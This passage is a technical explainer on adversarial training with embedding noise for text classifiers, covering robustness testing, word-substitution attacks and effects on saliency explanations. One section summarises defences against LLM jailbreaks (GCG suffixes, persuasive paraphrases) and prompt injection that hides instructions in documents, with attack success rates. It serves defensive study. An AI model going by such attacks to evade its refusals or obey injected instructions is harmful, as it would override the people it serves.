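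A longer search can reduce accuracy. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, tested FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with more search steps and no bound on the noise. On short reviews of films, a BERT classifier's accuracy was 92.4% after ordinary training, 93.4% with 30 search steps and 92.0% with 50. The test set has only 872 sentences, so the drop from 30 to 50 steps is about 12 sentences. On longer reviews, 50 steps did not reduce accuracy.

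They suggest that a long search pushes texts too far past the model's decision boundary. To test this, they replaced real words until a classifier changed its prediction, then trained another classifier on the altered texts with the original labels. Its accuracy on ordinary text was only about 15%. When they restored the last replaced word in each text, so that the first classifier was right again, accuracy returned to about 93%. Replacing words can change a text's meaning far more than small embedding noise does, but the experiment still shows why a clean term is a useful safeguard when the noise is large.

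In the medical-coding study, PGD made almost no difference to the predictions:

| Score on the 61 test summaries | Ordinary training | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (all code decisions pooled) | 67.7 ± 0.3 | 68.1 ± 0.5 |
| Macro F1 (every code counts equally) | 51.6 ± 0.7 | 52.1 ± 1.2 |
| Mean average precision | 72.0 ± 0.4 | 72.0 ± 0.7 |

The ± values are standard deviations over the ten seeds. The difference in micro F1 is about twice its standard error, but that error reflects only the randomness of training, because all ten runs used the same 61 summaries. Edin and colleagues also found negligible differences on the full MIMIC-III test set, which has 3,372 summaries. They trained on about 48,000 summaries, so the noise may have had less overfitting to prevent than on a small task such as RTE.

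### The same loop in large language models

Researchers now use embedding noise to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Attackers get around a model's refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts that disguise a request or add a string of tokens to it. One attack, GCG, finds this string by trying many token replacements, which is too slow to repeat at every training step. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) replaces this search with PGD on the prompt's embeddings.

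Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the CAT objective as

min over θ of −α · E[ log p(safe reply | X + δ*) − log p(harmful reply | X + δ*) ] − E[ log p(answer | ordinary prompt) ]

Here X contains the embeddings of a harmful request, and δ* is the noise that makes the harmful reply most likely, subject to a limit on the length of each token's noise. The first expectation raises the probability of the safe reply relative to the harmful one. The second keeps the model useful on ordinary prompts. It resembles the clean term in the medical-coding loss but uses different texts. A related method, CAPO, needs no ordinary prompts, because it compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the original model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the noise to hidden layers instead of the embeddings.

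*MixAT* (2025) describes a method that rewrites half of the harmful requests as persuasive paraphrases and then adds embedding noise to both halves. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The second column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, and the third gives the share of harmless requests that the model still answered.

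| Training | At least one attack worked | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Embedding noise (CAT) | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20.0 |
| Paraphrases | 77.5% | 94.0% | $8.9 |
| Paraphrases with noise (MixAT) | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11.2 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80.2 |

Noise and paraphrases protected against different attacks. GCG worked on 12.5% of requests after training on noise (CAT) and on 55.0% after training on paraphrases. An attack that uses paraphrases worked on 25.0% after CAT and on 2.5% after training on paraphrases. MixAT, which combines the two, did well against both attacks, with 12.5% for GCG and 0% for the paraphrase attack. The sample has only 40 requests, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the text of the paper gives MixAT's overall figure as 12.5% instead of 15.0%. But the overall gap between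 MixAT and either method alone is more than 20 requests.

MixAT took less time to train than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, even though each step took longer. On the same two processors, a MixAT step took about 48 seconds and a CAT step about 32.

*MixAT* also reports results for adversarial examples generated from the original model and kept the same throughout training. With these fixed examples, the overall attack rate on Zephyr-7B was 25%, twice the 12.5% with fresh ones. On Llama3-8B it was 52.5% instead of 25%. This is good evidence for repeating the search as the model changes, although the static version kept more than the noise constant.

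Two papers from 2026 change the outer problem but keep the same kind of search. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) replace the average loss over a batch with a loss that gives more weight to the hardest examples. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/T), where T is a temperature that adapts during training. With T = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88 instead of 0.5 each. On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 10.00% to 5.62% with CAT and from 44.12% to 20.63% with CAPO, using what they describe as a comparable amount of computation. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped every attack but answered only 65% of harmless queries.

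Fu and Wang instead penalise the variance of the embedding table's singular values, which measure how much the table stretches different directions. They prove, for a simplified transformer trained on linear regression, that the guarantee against changes to the original input improves with a larger noise bound during training, and is best when the singular values are neither too large nor too small. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness on six models. Multiplying the whole table by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so the penalty should also discourage large embeddings, which would weaken the effect of the noise.

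Training on embedding noise can protect a model less well than training on real text. *SecPO* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to take control of a model that reads it. In one experiment, the researchers added ten embeddings to each training example, starting from those of common words such as "the" and "and", and optimised them to attack the model. They tried six configurations on Llama-3.1-8B, varying the position of the embeddings and the length of the search. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written attacks, which also needed no search during training.

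## Testing whether the trained classifier is robust

A classifier can have a low training loss on noisy embeddings without being robust, either because the search found only weak noise, as may have happened in the medical-coding study, or because the model memorised the noise for its training texts. Testing the finished classifier requires a stronger embedding attack than the one used in training, then attacks that replace real words, and then a check of accuracy on unaltered text. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

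### A stronger attack on the embeddings

An embedding attack adds worst-case noise to the embeddings of texts that the model did not train on. The tester turns dropout off and keeps the noise bound from training, but searches more thoroughly, for example by taking 100 clipped sign steps instead of three or four. The tester also runs the search from several random starts in case one gets stuck, and repeats it with a second optimiser, such as Adam with a tanh reparameterisation, in case the first is faulty. Each model needs its own search because noise that makes one model misclassify a text may not affect another model.

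A text counts as robust only if every search fails to fool the classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 100 texts right without noise. One search fools it on 20 of them and another on 22, with 12 in common. Together they fool it on 30 texts, so the robust accuracy is 70%. Using only the first search would have given 80%, and using only the second 78%.

If extra steps also make the noise larger, the result is hard to interpret. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT with ten search steps of 0.01, starting from noise of length about 0.02. The noise could reach a length of at most about 0.12, far below their bound of 1. When they attacked the training texts with more than ten steps, accuracy fell sharply, but this may mean only that the model was not robust to larger noise. They could have tested whether the ten-step search had missed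 more damaging noise of the same size by taking 100 steps of 0.001 and clipping the total length at 0.12.

Repeating the attack at larger and larger bounds until the classifier fails on nearly every text gives a curve of robust accuracy against noise size. This curve allows a fair comparison between models trained with different bounds.

### Signs of a misleadingly weak gradient

An attack can fail because its gradient is useless, even though the classifier is easy to fool. In the three-number example from the first section, noise of up to 0.4 per input can lower the score from 1.25 to −0.15, which changes the prediction. If all three weights are multiplied by 100, the same noise lowers the score from 125 to −15, so it still changes the prediction. But at a score of 125, the loss is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. A search that starts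 from zero noise therefore stays there, and the classifier appears perfectly robust.

An attack on such a model should lower the score directly instead of raising the loss. This works because the gradient of the score is just the weights. With several classes, the attack can lower the correct class's score minus the highest other score.

Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- Random noise fools the classifier about as often as PGD noise of the same size.
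- One large step works better than many small ones within the same bound.
- Noise computed on a different model fools the classifier more often than noise computed on the classifier itself.
- Accuracy stays well above zero however large the bound is. With no limit on the noise, an attacker could turn the embeddings into those of a text from another class, so a working search should eventually succeed.

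### Robust overfitting

Even a strong attack doesn't show whether a classifier is robust on new texts if the tester runs it only on the training texts. Zhu and Rao trained BERT for up to 100 epochs on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and tracked its loss under a ten-step PGD attack. They used FreeLB and two related methods: TAVAT, which adjusts the noise token by token, and InfoBERT, which adds penalties based on information theory. With all three methods, the loss on noisy training sentences fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, while the loss on noisy test sentences kept rising. Zhu and Rao call this robust overfitting and think it happens because the model memorises the adversarial training data.

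A rise in loss can greatly overstate the drop in accuracy. If a model gets 80% of the noisy sentences right with near certainty and gives the correct label a probability of one in a million on the rest, its average loss is about 2.8. If that probability were 0.4, the average loss would be about 0.2, but the accuracy would still be 80%. A tester should therefore report both loss and accuracy.

The usual remedies for overfitting did not help much. Dropout stopped the rise in test loss only at rates of 0.7 or more, which left robust accuracy low. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, did not stop the rise at all. Zhu and Rao had more success with flooding, which replaces the training loss J by

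|J − b| + b

where b is a small constant. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.3 stays at 0.3, but a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16. Below 0.1 the gradient changes sign, so training pushes the loss back up and the model cannot fit the noisy texts perfectly. Under PGD, the test loss stopped rising and robust accuracy improved.

The improvement carried over only partly to attacks that use real words. One such attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar ones. The table gives robust accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on SST-2 and for DeBERTa, a newer model of the same family, on the news dataset AG News.

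| Training | SST-2 | SST-2 with flooding | AG News | AG News with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.00% | – | 12.60% | – |
| FreeLB | 8.94% | 11.93% | 26.00% | 26.60% |
| TAVAT | 14.56% | 11.24% | 25.60% | 21.10% |
| InfoBERT | 6.31% | 6.77% | 27.50% | 29.50% |

Flooding made TAVAT less robust on both datasets. The largest gain, for FreeLB on SST-2, was about 26 of 872 sentences. Without adversarial training, flooding gave between 4.13% and 7.49% on SST-2, depending on b, compared with 7.00% for ordinary training. This contradicts *Flooding-X* (2022), in which Liu, Zheng and colleagues reported that flooding makes BERT much more robust without any adversarial noise.

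### Attacks that replace real words

TextFooler removes each word in turn to see how much the prediction changes. It then replaces the most influential words with neighbours from a table of word vectors, until the prediction flips or the candidates run out. BERT-Attack is similar but gets its candidates from a language model that predicts hidden words. TextBugger changes individual characters as well as whole words.

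Testing with one such attack is not enough. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on SST-2 using examples from TextFooler. TextFooler's success rate fell from 82.8% to 43.6%, but BERT-Attack's fell only from 86.4% to 76.4%, and that of their own gradient-based attack, TextGrad, fell from 93.5% to 81.8%. Anyone who tested the model with TextFooler alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

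Hou and colleagues warn that many attacks of this type produce ambiguous texts or change the meaning so much that human readers would also choose a different label. Counting these texts as successful attacks makes a classifier look less robust than it is, so someone should read a sample of the altered texts. A report of robust accuracy should also state where the replacement words came from, how many words the attack could change and how many times it could query the model.

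### Why robustness to noise may not carry over to words

Embedding noise moves every token, but much less than a substitution moves the few tokens it replaces. If noise with a total length of 0.2 is spread evenly over a 268-word review, each word moves about 0.012. If two similar words are 0.62 apart, as in the earlier example, that is only about 2% of the distance between them, and replacing one with the other is a move about three times as long as the noise across the whole review.

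Training on small noise can help against word replacements if the model's response is roughly linear between the original word and its replacement. Suppose the two are 0.62 apart, and moving towards the replacement lowers the correct class's score by 2 per unit of distance. If training reduces this rate to 0.5, the full replacement lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 1.24. But the score might stay flat at first and drop suddenly halfway to the replacement. Noise of size 0.012 doesn't reach that point, so the training loss does not penalize the drop.

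A classifier can also do badly on the embedding attack and well on the substitution attack, so neither test can replace the other. The embedding attack can shift every token's embedding at once, each in any direction. The substitution attack can only swap in real words, and few of those may lie in a direction that harms the prediction.

### Conflicting results on word substitution

In 2022, Altinisik and colleagues found that training BERT on altered text protected it better than training it on embedding noise. They trained one model with three PGD steps and noise of length at most 0.003, another on synonym substitutions from an attack called A2T, and a third on back-translations, which are texts translated into another language and back. The table gives the attack success rates on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. Lower rates are better. The BAE attack takes its replacement words from a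 language model, and the PSO attack takes them from a dictionary of word meanings.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Embedding noise (PGD) | A2T substitutions | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6% | 94.7% | 86.5% | 45.9% |
| A2T | 59.5% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 36.4% |
| BAE | 68.8% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 41.4% |
| PSO | 46.4% | 66.2% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Average | 63.8% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 41.6% |

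PGD training made the model more vulnerable to TextFooler and PSO but less vulnerable to A2T. The results for TextFooler and A2T followed the same pattern on short film reviews. The results may differ between attacks because A2T uses the loss gradient at each embedding to choose which words to replace. PGD training changes this gradient, so it may have led A2T to choose less effective targets without making the model much less sensitive to replacing the most effective ones. TextFooler chooses words by checking how the model's output changes when each one is deleted, so it does not depend on the gradient.

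In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) cite two earlier papers as evidence that embedding noise has a limited effect: *Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training in Natural Language Understanding* by Li and Qiu (2021), which introduced TAVAT, and *Flooding-X*. But they report large gains from their own method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), which uses only embedding noise and no list of synonyms.

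FAT finds the noise in a single gradient step, starting from small random noise with the same signs as the noise for that text in the previous epoch. The table gives robust accuracy under TextFooler for BERT-base, on 800 test texts per dataset. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the DBpedia task is to identify the topic of an encyclopedia entry. The figures for ordinary and PGD training on the first three datasets come from *Flooding-X*.

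| Dataset | Ordinary training | PGD training | FAT, 10 epochs | FAT, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 70.8% |
| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 29.1% | 48.3% |
| DBpedia | 19.0% | 66.5% | – | 92.0% |

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the older figures also include substantial gains. PGD training added less than two percentage points on IMDB, but 17 on AG News and 23 on QNLI.

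The number of training epochs accounts for most of the remaining gap between FAT and PGD. After ten epochs, FAT was no better than PGD on AG News and about one point better on QNLI. Yang and colleagues trained FAT for 30 epochs because its search is faster, so 30 epochs took about as long as ten epochs of PGD. When they trained with PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, PGD's robust accuracy was between FAT's 70.8% and the 67.3% of a version of FAT with an ordinary random start.

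This seems to conflict with the robust overfitting that Zhu and Rao found, where test loss rose from the early epochs. But they measured loss under embedding noise on short sentences, while Yang and colleagues measured accuracy under word substitutions, mostly on longer texts, so both findings could hold for the same model. Alternatively, longer training may have made the models more confident, so that removing a single word barely changed the probabilities TextFooler uses to choose which words to replace. A model given thirty epochs of ordinary training would have been a useful control, but Yang and colleagues do not report one.

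The number of search steps does not seem to explain the gap. On 1,000 reviews, the noise from one step and from several steps had the same sign in over 90% of coordinates, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But this comparison gives little information about the size of the noise, and in many studies the noise is also larger when there are more steps.

Altinisik and colleagues may have found so little benefit because their noise was too small. They limited its length to 0.003, while Yang and colleagues took a step of length 0.2, about 67 times as long if both lengths refer to a whole text. Yang and colleagues also tried steps from 0.1 to 1.0 and still got higher robust accuracy than with any other method they compared, but they tried nothing near 0.003. Altinisik and colleagues may also have trained for much less time than Yang and colleagues, since they give training times for only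 four epochs.

But larger noise does not guarantee a large gain. In Zhu and Rao's SST-2 experiment, FreeLB's noise could reach about 0.12 in sentences averaging 17 words, or about 0.03 per word. That is more than twice the per-word noise in a typical IMDB review with FAT, yet FreeLB raised robust accuracy only from 7.00% to 8.94%. Short sentences may be harder to protect because one replaced word can carry most of the evidence for the label.

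Differences in the attacks make the BERT comparison less certain. *Flooding-X* reports that TextBugger made an average of 2,988 queries per IMDB review against the flooding model, which had 62.3% robust accuracy. Against FAT it made only 1,687, although FAT's robust accuracy was higher, at 75.0%. An attack that fails more often usually needs more queries, so the two studies may have used different settings.

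The results for RoBERTa avoid this problem because Yang and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. On IMDB, robust accuracy under TextFooler was 14.5% with ordinary training, 49.4% with PGD, 66.8% with TAVAT and 74.4% with FAT. For comparison, ASCC, which trains on mixtures of synonym embeddings, reached 51.9%. These results are the best evidence that embedding noise can protect against word substitutions, though they come from one dataset.

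The protection is much weaker against other attacks. GBDA, which has full access to the model and uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, reduced the accuracy of BERT trained with FAT to 46.8% on IMDB, still far above the 0.4% left by ordinary training. MAYA, which rephrases whole sentences as well as replacing words, reduced it to 8.8%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues do not report a multi-step attack on the embeddings, which would be a useful test because training on one-step noise can fail suddenly, as it did for some image classifiers.

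### Search engines and reward models

A large attack budget can make the gains from PGD training look small. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied three kinds of text-scoring models: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. They trained each model on the clean loss plus the loss under noise from one PGD step. An attack succeeded if its edits made an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer score higher than the preferred one.

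The attacks ran for up to 512 steps and tested up to 256 altered texts at each step. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of edits in brackets.

| Model and attack | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever, simple character and word edits | 99.7% (63) | 98.6% (80) |
| Retriever, swaps proposed by a language model | 100% (34) | 100% (36) |
| Reranker, simple edits | 94.2% (122) | 91.1% (168) |
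| Reranker, swaps proposed by a language model | 93.8% (88) | 94.9% (91) |
| Reward model, simple edits | 93.3% (98) | 89.0% (148) |
| Reward model, swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 98.0% (66) |

Most attacks still succeeded but needed more edits. A limit of 70 edits could have made the difference between the two retrievers under simple edits look much larger. Tamber and colleagues show this effect with a retriever trained on simple edits. Its advantage over the ordinary retriever looked much larger when they used a smaller search with at most 128 steps. They therefore compare the number of edits as well as the success rate.

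These attacks are also harsher than TextFooler because the attacker does not need to preserve the meaning of an irrelevant passage. An attack can make hundreds of edits that turn the passage into nonsense and still count as a success. Training also lasted only one or two epochs, so the small gains do not contradict the results Yang and colleagues got after 30 epochs.

PGD training gave little protection against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the retriever's score in 31.2% of cases after ordinary training and in 28.2% after PGD training. Training on inserted sentences reduced the rate to 10.2% but gave almost no protection against word swaps. Combining PGD with simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and insertions in training worked best overall. For reward models, this combination lowered the success rate of simple edits to 62.7%, but swaps proposed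 by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

### Accuracy on unaltered text

Robustness figures mean little without accuracy on unaltered text, and the attack success rate can be especially misleading. Suppose one classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right before an attack and 30 after it, while another gets 60 right before and 30 after. Both have a robust accuracy of 30%. But if the success rate counts only texts classified correctly before the attack, it is 67% for the first and 50% for the second, so the second looks more robust only because it made more mistakes to begin with.

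Training with small noise often slightly improves accuracy on unaltered text. In the comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, PGD training raised accuracy on IMDB from 93.49% to 93.80%, while training on A2T substitutions lowered it to 92.59%. On Yelp reviews, which the same models had not trained on, accuracy was 91.24% after ordinary training, 92.11% after PGD and 89.97% after A2T. FAT matched ordinary training on IMDB at 95.0%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell once the noise became large, especially on QNLI.

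In a step-size study of BERT, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed that larger noise reduces accuracy. They also found that, at the same step size on SST-2, PGD made the model more robust than FreeLB did but reduced accuracy more. FreeLB still converged at step sizes where PGD did not.

They explain the difference between the two methods with a first-order approximation. If step t adds noise δₜ = α·gₜ, where gₜ is the current gradient and α the step size, it raises the loss by about gₜ·δₜ, which equals ‖δₜ‖²/α. PGD trains on the final point, so its loss includes the gains from all k steps:

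PGD: L(x) + (1/α) · Σ ‖δₜ‖²

In FreeLB's average, early steps contribute to nearly all the points along the way, and late steps to only a few:

FreeLB: L(x) + (1/α) · Σ [(k − t + 1)/k] · ‖δₜ‖²

With three steps, the weights are 1, 1 and 1 for PGD and 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for FreeLB. The noise therefore has two thirds as much total weight in FreeLB as in PGD, while the clean loss has the same weight in both.

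The derivation leaves out gradient normalisation. With normalised steps, every δₜ has length α, and the gain from each step is α times the length of the gradient instead. The weights stay the same, so the explanation still holds. It also suggests that comparing PGD and FreeLB at a single step size is slightly unfair. A better comparison would plot robust accuracy against accuracy on unaltered text for each method over a range of step sizes.

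### The untested medical-coding models

Edin and colleagues report no attack on their trained models in the paper or its appendices, so the study does not show whether PGD made the classifier more robust. The F1 scores were nearly unchanged, but they measure performance only on unaltered summaries.

The released model weights would make an embedding attack fairly easy to run. Since each summary has several codes, a tester could search separately for noise that removes each code the model correctly suggests. The training bound of 10⁻⁵ is probably too small for a useful test on its own, since even the ordinary model may keep almost all its codes. A more informative test would raise the bound step by step for both models and compare the sizes at which they lose half of their correct suggestions. Repeating this for the ten training runs of each method would show whether any difference is larger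 than the variation between runs.

Word substitution would take more work. Attacking ordinary BERT took TextFooler about 1,500 queries per IMDB review, or roughly six per word. At that rate, a 3,000-word discharge summary would need about 17,000 queries for a single code. A tester might therefore use a few hundred summaries and a handful of common codes. Medical coders would also have to filter the replacement words to prevent swaps such as "chronic" for "acute".

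If the PGD-trained models are no more robust than the ordinary ones, the study's comparison of their explanations cannot show whether robustness improves explanations.

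## How invariance to embedding noise changes explanations

An explanation of a prediction uses the original text, without noise, so PGD training can change the explanation only by changing the model. For small noise, a short derivation shows which changes to the model lower the training loss.

### From worst-case noise to a gradient penalty

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th number in the embeddings, and δᵢ the noise on that number. If the noise is small, the loss changes almost linearly:

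L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Under an l-infinity bound, each product gᵢδᵢ can reach its own maximum of ε·|gᵢ|, when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Adding up these maxima gives

max over δ of L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

Training on the worst noise is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient's l1 norm, the sum of its absolute values.

In the same way, bounding the Euclidean length of the noise leads to a penalty on the Euclidean length (l2 norm) of the gradient, as in input gradient regularisation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives both penalties from one general rule and traces the l2 version back to double backpropagation, a 1991 method.

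In the three-number example from the first section, the loss gradient at the clean input is (−0.446, 0.223, −0.111), and its absolute values sum to 0.780. With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.078. The true rise is 0.089 because the loss curves upwards. For a linear classifier like this one, the same calculation gives the exact change in the score for noise of any size, and only the conversion from score to loss is curved.

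### When dropping a weak feature pays

A penalty on absolute values can favor a model that ignores weak features entirely. Suppose a linear classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from 21 inputs. One strong input has a weight of 1 and averages 1 times the label. The other 20 inputs are weak, and each has a weight of 0.05 and averages 0.05 times the label. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

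On ordinary data, the average margin is 1 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.05. The absolute weights sum to 2, so noise with ε = 0.1 lowers the average margin by 0.2, to 0.85. Without the weak inputs, the average margin under the same noise would be 1 − 0.1 = 0.90.

| Permitted noise | Average margin with all inputs | Average margin with the strong input alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Up to 0.1 per input | 0.85 | 0.90 |
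| Up to 0.00001 per input | 1.04998 | 0.99999 |
| Euclidean length up to 0.1 | 0.948 | 0.900 |
| Euclidean length up to 0.458 | 0.580 | 0.542 |

Each weak input adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the margin, but noise on that input can reduce the margin by up to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. In this example, an input is worth keeping only if its average strength is greater than ε. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the same rule would remove almost no inputs.

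The last two rows show why the choice of norm matters. With noise of Euclidean length 0.458, the length it would have if all 21 inputs moved by 0.1, the classifier still does better with the weak inputs than without them, because their small weights add little to the length of the whole weight vector. Input gradient regularisation would therefore keep them, at least in a linear model.

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this rule for training one-layer models. They consider a group of features that is independent of the other features given the label. If the group's average strength is below ε, a training step on the worst-case noise shrinks its weights on average, and it shrinks them more the further the strength is below ε. Their result covers single steps, so it does not describe the final model.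 The average strength also ignores variation between examples, and many weak features can be valuable together because their errors cancel out.

Even a very small ε can affect which classifier training selects when several are equally accurate. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied an objective closely related to adversarial training for two-layer networks. They let the training set and the network grow while ε shrinks to zero. In the limit, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers possible, one that minimises the average l1 norm of its gradient plus a measure of complexity.

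However, if ε shrinks too fast, the randomness of the training sample will outweigh the penalty. One rate that Lunk and colleagues allow is ε = n^(−1/3) for n training examples. For the roughly 48,000 summaries in the medical-coding study, this gives about 0.03, nearly 3,000 times the bound of 10⁻⁵. The comparison is rough because the right ε also depends on the scale of the inputs, but it suggests that the tie-breaking argument does little to support such a small bound.

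### From the gradient to the scores a reader sees

The effect of losing the weak inputs depends on how an explanation calculates its scores. If the scores are plain gradients, the strong input gets 1 and each weak input gets 0.05, so the weak inputs make up half of the total. If the scores are gradients multiplied by inputs, the strong input gets 1 and each weak input gets 0.0025 for an average positive example. The weak inputs then make up only 5% of the total, so losing them changes the explanation little.

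Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline u (often all zeros) to the input x, then multiplies the average by x − u. For a model F that applies a single function to a weighted sum, Chalasani and colleagues show that the score of input i is

[F(x) − F(u)] · (xᵢ − uᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (xⱼ − uⱼ)wⱼ

In the three-number example with a baseline of zero, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.777. The formula divides this rise of 0.277 among the inputs in the ratio 1.0 : 0.2 : 0.05, giving them scores of 0.222, 0.044 and 0.011. An input with zero weight gets a score of zero, so in these models sparse weights lead to sparse explanations.

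Deep networks can have flat regions where the gradient is misleading. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so the gradient and input-times-gradient scores are both zero, but integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives a score of 1.

This flat region is also ideal under adversarial training, since noise of up to 1 cannot change the output at x = 2. PGD training penalises the gradient at and near the training texts, but not along the whole path to a distant baseline. A model could therefore become robust by learning a plateau like this one for *pneumonia*. The word would still decide the prediction, but its input-times-gradient score would fall, so a low score after adversarial training does not prove that the model has stopped using a word.

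Some explanations use as scores the attention weights with which the decoder combines the tokens' rows. The penalty constrains these weights even less directly. Suppose two rows each support a code with a value of 1, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The output is 1, and it would still be 1 if noise swapped the weights. The training objective does not discourage this swap because it leaves the loss no higher, but the swap would change which token a reader sees as the most important.

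### Smaller, sparser or steadier scores

A model that responds less to embedding noise can produce smaller token scores, fewer high scores, or scores that change less when the text changes. None of these changes guarantees that the explanation will show a reader different words. The table gives invented scores for four tokens in a summary that mentions pneumonia. The Gini index measures how unevenly the total score is distributed across tokens, and higher values mean that fewer tokens account for most of it.

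| Token | Ordinary model | Smaller scores | Sparser, same order | Sparser, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pneumonia* | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ward name | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| *cough* | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| comma | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the software highlights the two highest-scoring tokens, only the scores in the last column change which words it highlights. The last two columns contain the same four numbers, so any measure of sparsity is equal for both. A fixed cut-off would highlight fewer tokens when all scores shrink, but choosing a new cut-off for each model would remove this effect.

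Evidence from image classifiers suggests that gradients can get smaller without getting sparser. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with l1 penalties, l2 penalties, one-step noise and PGD. At matching strengths, the methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Across the networks, the average l1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to its average l2 norm. If the gradients had become sparser, the l1 norm should have fallen faster than the l2 norm. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have an l2 norm of 1, but their l1 norms are 2 and 1.

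Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training made explanations sparser. They measured how much adversarial training and an l1 penalty on the weights each raised the Gini index of integrated gradients relative to ordinary training. They used deep networks for the first three datasets, which contain images, and logistic regression for the other two, which are tabular.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, l1 weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
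|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The weight penalty did nearly as well as the gradient penalty in the logistic regressions, where the input gradients are proportional to the weights. It did much worse in the deep networks, so sparse weights are no substitute for penalizing the gradient. The largest gain was on Spambase, which describes emails mostly by how often certain words occur. Dropping an input there usually means dropping a word, whereas dropping one number from an embedding does not.

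The results may differ from those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues because of the size of the noise, the type of explanation or the method of averaging over images. The two sets of results at least show that smaller gradients do not necessarily produce sparser explanations.

Chalasani and colleagues proved that in one-layer models, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest possible sum of absolute integrated-gradients scores between x and a permitted noisy input. In the three-number example, this sum is the 0.089 by which the worst noise raises the loss. They use the sum as a proxy for how unstable explanations are. However, it explains how the loss changes between two inputs, which is related but not identical to how the explanation of the prediction changes.

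In deep networks, a stable output does not guarantee a stable gradient. For example, suppose a model's output includes a small ripple, 0.001·sin(1000x). Noise in x can change the ripple by at most 0.002, so adversarial training is unlikely to remove it unless the noise is also tiny. But the ripple's gradient swings between −1 and 1 as x changes by about 0.003, which could completely rearrange a gradient-based explanation.

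Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training had mixed effects on image classifiers' saliency maps, which show each pixel's score as brightness. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Gini index of plain gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68, meaning that the scores were more concentrated in a few pixels. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. However, a measure that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output worsened from 2.33 to 2.55. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 90.9% to 80.5%.

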